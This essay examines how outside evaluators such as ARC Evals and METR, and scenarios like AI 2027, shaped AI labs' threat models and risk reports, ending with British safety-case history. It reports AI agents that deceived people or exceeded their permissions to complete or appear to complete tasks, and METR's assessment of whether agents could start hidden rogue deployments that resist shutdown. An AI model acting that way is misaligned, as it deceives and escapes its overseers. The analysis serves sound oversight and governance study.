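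Anthropic has moved toward ARC Evals' text on how to treat danger from rivals' models, and has become less strict in doing so. ARC Evals would have let a lab keep scaling if its rivals' models posed an unacceptable danger. The lab would first have had to exhaust other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy measured a model's risk against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic can rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar dangers, provided its board and trust approve.

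Commercial pressure explains this change at least as well as ARC Evals' text does. But the episode shows that outsiders do not always write stricter rules than labs do. A lab may also adopt an evaluator's exception without most of the demanding conditions attached to it.

ARC Evals did not expect voluntary policies to be enough. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies* originally called such policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes, wording that survives in a repost. A month later, after readers worried that ARC Evals seemed to offer a substitute for regulation, it edited the text to say that voluntary commitments would be insufficient. People who think authority over labs matters more than who writes the threat models could argue that most outside threat models are insufficient too, since a lab that adopts one voluntarily can also drop it.

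### How AI research became a threshold

AI that automates AI research could speed up progress so much that safeguards fall behind. ARC Evals mentioned this alongside human extinction as a danger that would require protections far beyond any that existed. It suggested that a lab might commit to pausing indefinitely if a model came close to posing such a danger.

Anthropic had again published first. Its September 2023 policy listed "autonomous AI research" among its early guesses about what would define the next level, ASL-4. But in Anthropic's threat model, the model's weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program", while ARC Evals was worried about the acceleration itself, whoever caused it. If one had copied the other, the two threat models would probably be more alike.

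Neither needed to copy the idea. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and people who worried about AI had discussed the possibility for decades. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, also treated fully autonomous AI research as a critical danger, and Google DeepMind's framework covered machine-learning research in 2024. Several labs adopted this old idea within eight months, as one would expect if their staff already believed it and could now write it into the new policies.

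METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Yet the best publicly documented lab decisions depended on other dangers, namely biological weapons for Claude Opus 4, hacking for Astra, and dishonesty and unauthorized actions for GPT-6.1 Astra.

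### AI 2027 and the tabletop exercises

The best-known outside scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. It follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain as AI agents take over more and more of its research. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and humanity loses control, while in the other, the company slows down in time. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

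*AI 2027* reached powerful readers, including Vice President JD Vance, who said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. But it came too late to be the source of the central threat model in lab policy, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both written about automated AI research in 2023.

*AI 2027* could still have made the danger more vivid, and labs' later warnings do resemble it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. That is close to the scenario's happier ending. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) described a number of researchers and industry leaders who believed the risk of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. Cotra attributed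 this belief to recent incidents of misaligned behavior and an apparent acceleration in AI progress. These developments could have alarmed people who had never read *AI 2027*.

A defender of the scenario could argue, as Wack might have, that people recognize events sooner when they have already imagined them. An executive who had read about OpenBrain might have seen an agent's unauthorized behavior as an early sign of a larger problem rather than as a bug. This is plausible, but such an effect would leave no evidence that outsiders could find.

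The AI Futures Project has also run its tabletop exercise for others, including lab researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Players take roles such as the head of the leading lab, the US president or the AI systems themselves, and decide what to do as the technology advances in a scenario they did not write. Nobody appears to have measured players' judgments before and after the exercise, as Phadnis and colleagues did with freight experts, so claims about its effects rest on impressions.

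In the game Intelligence Rising, current and future decision-makers form teams that play governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to sustain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators thought the game had succeeded in exposing players to the difficulties of governing AI.

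These observations come from the people who run the game and cover only what players did during it. They don't show whether a player who worked at a lab went back and argued for tighter security. Players also give up nothing when they stop an imaginary training run. The observations could still help whoever writes a lab's threat models. If team after team neglects the same danger, those specialists have a reason to ask whether their own executives would too.

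RAND, an American research institute, has also run exercises on advanced AI, in which players act as government officials responding to a crisis. These exercises might show how the US government would react to a lab's mistake, but they are not evidence about how a lab decides whether to release a model.

No public record connects *AI 2027* or any of these exercises to a lab's decision about training, release or safeguards. This doesn't prove that the exercises had no effect, but supporters who present them as a way to change what labs do are relying on hope and analogies with other fields.

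### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a third group of outsiders, has access to the labs' confidential information, which the writers of *AI 2027* lacked. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess regularly whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. The first result, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was released in May 2026 and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

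METR chose the threat model. It asked whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed).

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources. It wrote a private report for each company, and after the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose, it wrote the public report.

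METR concluded that during the assessment, from February 16 to March 16, internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

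The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

### The terms of the assessment

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. By contrast, when METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, it had to submit its post for approval. The new terms did not immediately become standard. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that METR review in October but made no redactions.

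In the Frontier Risk Report, the companies still had two ways to influence what readers learned. They could redact or anonymize anything confidential about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also withdraw without an announcement at any time before they approved the release of their information. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another withdrew after reading a private report it disliked.

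METR also restrained itself. It says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons may have kept all four companies in the project, but it gave up a source of pressure, because a company that looks worse than its competitors has a commercial reason to improve.

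Under the definition of authorship used in this debate, METR controlled the report's scenario and conclusions but shared control over what was left out. The companies controlled whether there would be a report. METR still had much more control than the gpt-oss reviewers did.

None of the four companies appears to have published a formal response, but changes that METR would have welcomed did follow. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic introduced this step by citing its pledge from the previous month and the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It also mentioned METR's earlier reviews of its risk reports. The pilot may have made the companies more comfortable with giving outsiders access, but political pressure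 is at least as good an explanation.

The other change was to training. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. This was consistent with METR's earlier warning, in May, about agents acting without permission. But OpenAI attributed its pause to the Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra. A publicly embarrassing incident is a more obvious cause than METR's report, which was published two months earlier and did not single out any company.

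METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. The second round could test the process's influence on companies much better than the first if METR published the weaknesses it had raised privately, along with which ones each company had fixed and when. The companies would have to agree to this disclosure, and those that had fixed the fewest weaknesses would have the strongest reason to refuse.

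### Shared beliefs and shared colleagues

A rival explanation for all three routes is that labs may adopt outside ideas because their own staff already hold them, often after working with the people who wrote them down. If so, the outside text would be a sign of what the labs were already going to do rather than a cause.

There is a lot of evidence that people who write threat models outside the labs have close ties to them. ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano with much of the content of its 2023 framework, and he had once led alignment research at OpenAI (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he wrote *AI 2027*. People also move from outside organizations to the labs. Evan Hubinger spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, before joining Anthropic, and he defended the company's first responsible scaling policy within a month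 of its release in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a charitable funder, where he had led research on AI risk, to help shape the character of Anthropic's models.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has over it.

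These ties weaken the case for influence, but they do not make the outside work redundant. People who agree that a danger is real can still lack a rule for responding to it. Without ARC Evals, Anthropic's staff might have feared catastrophe just as much in 2023, but they would have had to get the autonomy tests, and perhaps the promise to pause, from somewhere else. Anthropic's acknowledgments support this, although thanking a respected nonprofit is also good publicity. The rival explanation is much stronger for automated AI research, because the labs' staff had known about that idea for years.

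A company with few such ties, such as Meta, would be a better test. Meta published thresholds in February 2025, having promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments secured similar commitments from 16 companies. Thresholds therefore spread beyond the first few labs partly because governments asked for them. This favors the authority view, although outsiders had helped to invent such thresholds.

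Ties to a lab can also give an outside threat model more influence. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave automated AI research as his first reason for thinking that loss of control could come very soon, the danger ARC Evals had named three years earlier. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

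Proposals to involve decision-makers would have executives help write threat models, whereas OpenAI gave someone who had already written one a place among the people who oversee its decisions. He developed his threat model outside the company, so he is less likely than most directors to have shaped it to suit a launch. But he now shares responsibility for OpenAI's success, and outsiders can no longer treat his judgment of the company as independent. He asked them to judge OpenAI by behavior and results they can verify. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks after he announced he was joining, but nothing public shows that he played a part.

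## When a lab and an outside evaluator assess the same risk

Influence is easier to trace when readers can compare what a lab and an outsider write about the same risk. Since October 2025 METR has repeatedly responded in public to Anthropic's risk reports, and in November 2026 it added its own assessment. These documents are the closest the labs offer to an experiment on authorship, but the comparison is flawed because METR usually read Anthropic's argument before forming a view and relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had chosen to share. The models also became more capable from one review to the next.

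### From the pilot to the missing answer

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the report.

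METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the outside check on Anthropic's own assessment. Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages would have changed a reader's mind. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but this agreement is hard to interpret. The risk may have been very low, or METR may have accepted too much of Anthropic's framing.

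The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, shows more of what a reviewer can change. METR (2026) reviewed a draft dated February 11 and a revised draft it received on March 3. In March it published both reviews with an account of how they differed, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later draft. Publishing both reviews let readers see what Anthropic had revised between drafts. METR also used evidence that Anthropic had not supplied, including its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete.

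In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in AI or any other field. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about how they used the model, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed, and its questions too coarse. Even if all 16 had answered "no", a random sample of that size could not rule out that one in six of their colleagues would have answered "yes".

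One of the 16 had left a question blank, and Anthropic had counted the blank as a "no". This was a small mistake, but it presumably made the model look less capable and so favored the report's conclusion. An outsider can confirm this kind of mistake by looking at the answers, but can't settle a dispute about how likely a catastrophe is in the same way.

METR found a larger gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that its models could not fully automate research, but the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

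METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 persuaded it, such as METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Nobody deciding on the release could have used that evidence. A lab that reads only the verdict of such a review will conclude that its process worked, even though its argument didn't support the correct answer it reached.

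### The same verdict for different reasons

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the estimate with eight claims. Some concern what the models can do, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern what the models are inclined to do, or whether safeguards would limit the harm. Another is that the threat modeling is sufficient, which authors are badly placed to judge because they cannot list the scenarios they have failed to imagine. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment.

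Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

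Anthropic and METR both rated the risk "low" but disagreed about why. Good safeguards might keep the risk low for several generations of models, but limited capabilities do so only until somebody trains a more capable model, and Anthropic already had one, the unreleased Model 2. An executive who accepted METR's reasoning would want a new assessment before each large step in capability and would spend more on monitoring in the meantime, while one who had read only the rating would have no reason to do either.

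METR disclosed that its review was "relatively lightweight" and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review also covered just one section of that report, so Anthropic had already decided which dangers METR would review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought it odd that the core threat models left out hacking, though he understood the argument that hacking alone might not be catastrophic enough. An evaluator who reviews a lab's report section by section can correct the rating of each hazard but is less likely to add a missing one.

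### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

Anthropic and METR differed most visibly over how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. By then Anthropic had a threshold for this danger, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version in the July 2026 policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, must also plausibly explain the increase. This threshold appears to be the one METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

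Anthropic stayed below that level in the public version of its August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as about 2 than as less than 2.

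These private figures help explain why METR, in its November review, thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. An indicator at 1.97 is hard to distinguish from 2, and Anthropic itself had written that it might be above the threshold.

Several documents from those months give different impressions of the same research:

| Document | Who controlled the text | How fast |
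|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Anthropic | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's private risk report, August | Anthropic | Just under 2 times, with more than 2 plausible |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic | At least 1.5 times |
| METR's assessment, November | METR, apart from Anthropic's redactions | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
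| Anthropic's stock market filing, as Cotra quoted it in November | Anthropic | "May imminently meet" the threshold |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is the source for the system card figure. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

The German banks in the earlier study also gave different answers for different purposes, but the two cases are only partly alike. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its own central estimate, and the company let an outsider read the version that included its doubts. The filing's wording could also reflect ordinary legal caution, since a company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a risk. Still, the firmest reassurance appeared in the document that most people would read.

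### What METR did inside Anthropic

METR had also collected its own evidence, which makes this the clearest case so far of an independent assessment rather than an external review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day as the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

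METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers doubt about each model's score but not about which models belong in the calculation. METR tried other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors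 do.

Access to unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. An outsider working from public information would probably have missed much of the acceleration, which supports the objection that outside authors know too little unless the lab gives them access.

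Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The benchmarks are less informative about open-ended work, and they are becoming less informative overall because the newest models get so many of the questions right.

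### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR had to decide why progress had accelerated as well as by how much. It was confident the reason was not faster growth in training compute. For late 2025, it thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. By October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had not reached a consensus.

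By METR's central figures, AI alone has less than doubled progress. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI explains 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have taken it to 1.8. Anthropic's public sentence was about how much AI had sped up research, so it could be true even if METR is right. The threshold, as Cotra summarizes it, is crossed if overall progress has doubled and AI plausibly explains the doubling. An author who chose to report AI's contribution could therefore report a figure below 2 even if the company had crossed its own threshold.

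Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also estimated that for AI to double overall progress through algorithms alone, Anthropic's researchers would have to improve algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast as before, because some progress comes from training on more computing power.

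Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that labor and experiments matter equally:

**Rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)**

With the same computing power, making algorithms improve twice as fast takes four times the labor, and three times as fast takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up, so Cotra put the current figure at about 10. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, so the similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence. METR (2026) had separately found that people reported working a median of 3 times faster with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and it had doubts about numbers of that size too.

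Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Cotra's kind of calculation assumes a fixed number of experiments, when Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to run more. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. Doubling progress through labor alone takes about 3.5 times as much labor, but if computing power also doubles, twice the labor is enough. In that case, Tadepalli estimates that AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

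This objection bears on the threshold, which excludes acceleration due to more computing power. METR had ruled out training compute, but a lab also uses computers for experiments that never become a product. Tadepalli's figure comes from a model of what Anthropic had reason to do, not from records of what it did, which outsiders can't look up. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have given outsiders some information about how Anthropic uses its computing power, though it would not have settled Tadepalli's question.

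### Why the author matters most near a threshold

In the earlier reviews, faults in Anthropic's text did not affect the verdict. Even if the survey about Opus 4.6 had been much worse, METR would still have had other evidence that the model was far from automating research. By August 2026, the evidence was so close to the threshold that ordinary wording choices decided which side Anthropic seemed to be on.

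The main benchmark estimate left room for different conclusions. If the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is read loosely as a spread of probabilities, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 is around 40 percent. An author could honestly write either that Anthropic probably hasn't crossed the line or that Anthropic can't rule out having crossed it, and the two statements would give the people in charge opposite impressions of what to do.

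The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10 percent higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.7. If the baseline period was unusually slow for Anthropic, as METR thought possible, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

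So many of the Gujarat auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit that their misreporting was evident. A single indicator at 1.97 doesn't show such a pattern, and Anthropic may simply have been close to 2. But the company had a stake in the result, because crossing the threshold is one of the conditions that require it to commission an external review. An author who judges a lab to be just below such a threshold therefore also helps decide whether anyone checks that judgment.

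METR could err in the other direction, because an evaluator that finds a crossed threshold attracts more attention than one that finds nothing. METR's word "plausible" also sets a low bar, although Anthropic had used the same word in private. Mowshowitz thought the result surprised METR, whose team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it somewhat less likely that METR went looking for this conclusion.

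### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic controlled which evidence readers could see, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR added a table of the topics it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

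The omissions affect some of the most important findings. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, this matters more than whether the current figure is 1.9 or 2.1. But readers can't check the finding because Anthropic removed the details.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, answered the criticism on X, writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He defended the redactions, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research.

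This argument is reasonable on safety grounds, since helping competitors accelerate would add to the danger METR was measuring. But a company protecting its commercial secrets would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz suspects the hidden evidence is stronger evidence of acceleration than the published benchmarks, and suggests that Congress subpoena it. A legislature or regulator with secure access to the full text could check METR's reasoning without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.

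### What the reviews changed

| METR's response | Access and Anthropic's rights | What METR concluded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the pilot, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions | Agreed that the risk was very low | Anthropic published the review with its report |
| Two reviews on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | An unredacted draft and other private material | Gave an opinion on each draft | Anthropic revised the report between the drafts |
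| Reviews on automated research, May 2026 | Private material, some of it from earlier work | Agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate | METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report |
| Review on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report only; Anthropic could veto or redact the review | Agreed that the risk was low, mainly because capabilities were limited | METR made small changes to its own wording and methods |
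| Review on automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data; Anthropic could redact | Agreed that the risk was low but thought the threshold plausibly crossed | Readers learned that Anthropic might have passed its threshold |
| Independent assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data; Anthropic could redact | Estimated that progress had roughly doubled | McCandlish publicly accepted many of the conclusions |

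Nothing in the last column is a safeguard or a release. Most of the changes are to wording, the lowest level on the ladder.

METR may have influenced what Anthropic measures. In May it recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier notice of progress, and by August the private report contained the indicator from which METR calculated 1.97. METR had also complained that Anthropic's argument ignored acceleration short of full automation, and two months later Anthropic had a new threshold defined by the speed of progress. This timing is consistent with METR having influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic was already monitoring itself for acceleration before the May review, and its staff could have reached the same view by watching their own models improve.

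METR's reviews in October and November came too late to explain Anthropic's best-known decision of the period. By August 14, two days after METR's team began its work on acceleration, the company had said that it did not plan to release Model 2. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called for the industry to slow down. In terms of N × A, Anthropic's leaders had already noticed this hazard, and METR's reviews gave everyone else better grounds for believing them.

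METR's other work may improve safeguards more than its reviews do. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

In September 2026, Gyges criticized METR for its ties to Anthropic, its small staff and its lack of authority. METR's own disclosures support some of these objections. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the acceleration team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

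Anthropic's influence over the text of METR's reports has varied between projects. For the September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). That is much closer to shared authorship than the November assessment, though both carry METR's name. Readers have to check the terms of each project to know how independent a METR document is.

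Money is less of a problem for METR than it was for the auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic did not pay for the acceleration assessment, but it gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That should let it hire more people and survive without any one lab's goodwill, but it still needs a lab to grant access to an unreleased model.

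METR's record since 2025 does not suggest that Anthropic has captured it. METR became more critical as it saw more. It agreed with the pilot report, called the evidence inadequate in May, and in November published the finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold. But the models were also becoming more dangerous, so even a captured evaluator might have had to sound more worried. METR has yet to reject Anthropic's estimate of the overall risk in a published review of one of the company's risk reports, and that would be the hardest thing to tell a company whose cooperation it needs.

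In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. This is the best reply to Gyges so far, because evaluators who can look things up for themselves depend less on what the company thinks to show them. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have that access for their review, and said they expected different terms to govern future work. Even the team that studied acceleration, which got more access than it had expected, worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

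But the new access addresses only the complaint about information. People who work beside Anthropic's staff every day will probably form more friendships there, and perhaps receive more job offers. The access also doesn't give METR any authority. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. McCandlish, who agreed with much of what METR found, remains one of the two people at Anthropic who decide whether a risk report is adequate and what happens as a result.

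## How to divide the writing of risk assessments and safety cases

METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic, but Anthropic's own officers decide whether a risk report is good enough. Companies in Britain's offshore oil and nuclear industries also write their own safety cases, but a regulator with legal powers over the companies reviews them. Two disasters, one on an oil platform and one in a military aircraft, influenced how those industries separate writing from checking.

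### Piper Alpha

In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, and killed 167 people. Within an hour and a half of the first explosion, several gas pipelines running up through the platform ruptured, cutting off the normal escape routes. No valves on the seabed could shut off the gas.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recalled in The Chemical Engineer that consultants had warned in 1986, two years before the fire, that a prolonged gas fire would be almost impossible to fight because the pipelines would take hours to lose pressure. The managers relied on emergency shutdown valves and a limited system for dousing the platform with water, and the first explosion wrecked both. In Energy Voice, Cullen said the managers had never assessed the hazards systematically and called this "a dangerously superficial approach".

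In terms of N × A, outsiders had noticed the hazard, but the people in charge did not act. Managers who had worked through the analysis themselves might have asked whether the valves would survive an explosion. On the authority view, they might still have declined to pay for seabed valves until someone required them to.

According to Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, government officials had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and even successfully prosecuted Occidental over some faults. But they had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Cullen proposed that every operator prepare a safety case and that a regulator review it continuously. He reasoned, according to a speaker in Hansard (1991), that operators always manage safety in practice, so they should analyze the hazards, install the controls and monitor their own performance. Barrell (1992) reports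 that the government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, including a single regulator for offshore safety.

Cullen therefore made the company write the safety case and strengthened the regulator at the same time. People can cite his reform in support of either involving decision-makers or strengthening authority, but they can't tell from Piper Alpha which matters more.

### The Nimrod safety case

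On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official review of the accident, recalled that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004 and 2005. The result was a lot of paperwork that described the aircraft as safe but missed obvious risks. He called this habit "paper safety" and thought such documents had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

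The defense company BAE Systems wrote the safety case with a project team from the ministry, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. An extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to passages in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the ministry's team signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully and rated the risk of a catastrophic fire as "Tolerable". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the criticism that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking".

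Many people involved also assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts. A lab's staff could easily make the same assumption about a model that resembles its predecessors.

Nimrod is better evidence against buying a safety case from a contractor and not reading it than against having an outsider write one who is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. BAE worked for the ministry, and Haddon-Cave found that safety cases of this kind tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted. The ministry's own staff also made one of the worst mistakes when they rated the fire risk.

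The review still recommended doing more of the work in-house. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the review's six principles for such documents, one of which is "Home-grown".

### What Britain's nuclear regulator expects

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) drew on the Nimrod Review for its current guide for inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases*. The organization with the legal duty for a site owns the safety case. Authority over the case should lie with competent people inside that organization, usually those directly responsible for safety. They can commission work from others but must understand the argument and its assumptions well enough to act on it. Operators and other users must help prepare the case. (Crews at the Nimrod's base had not even known that the original one existed.)

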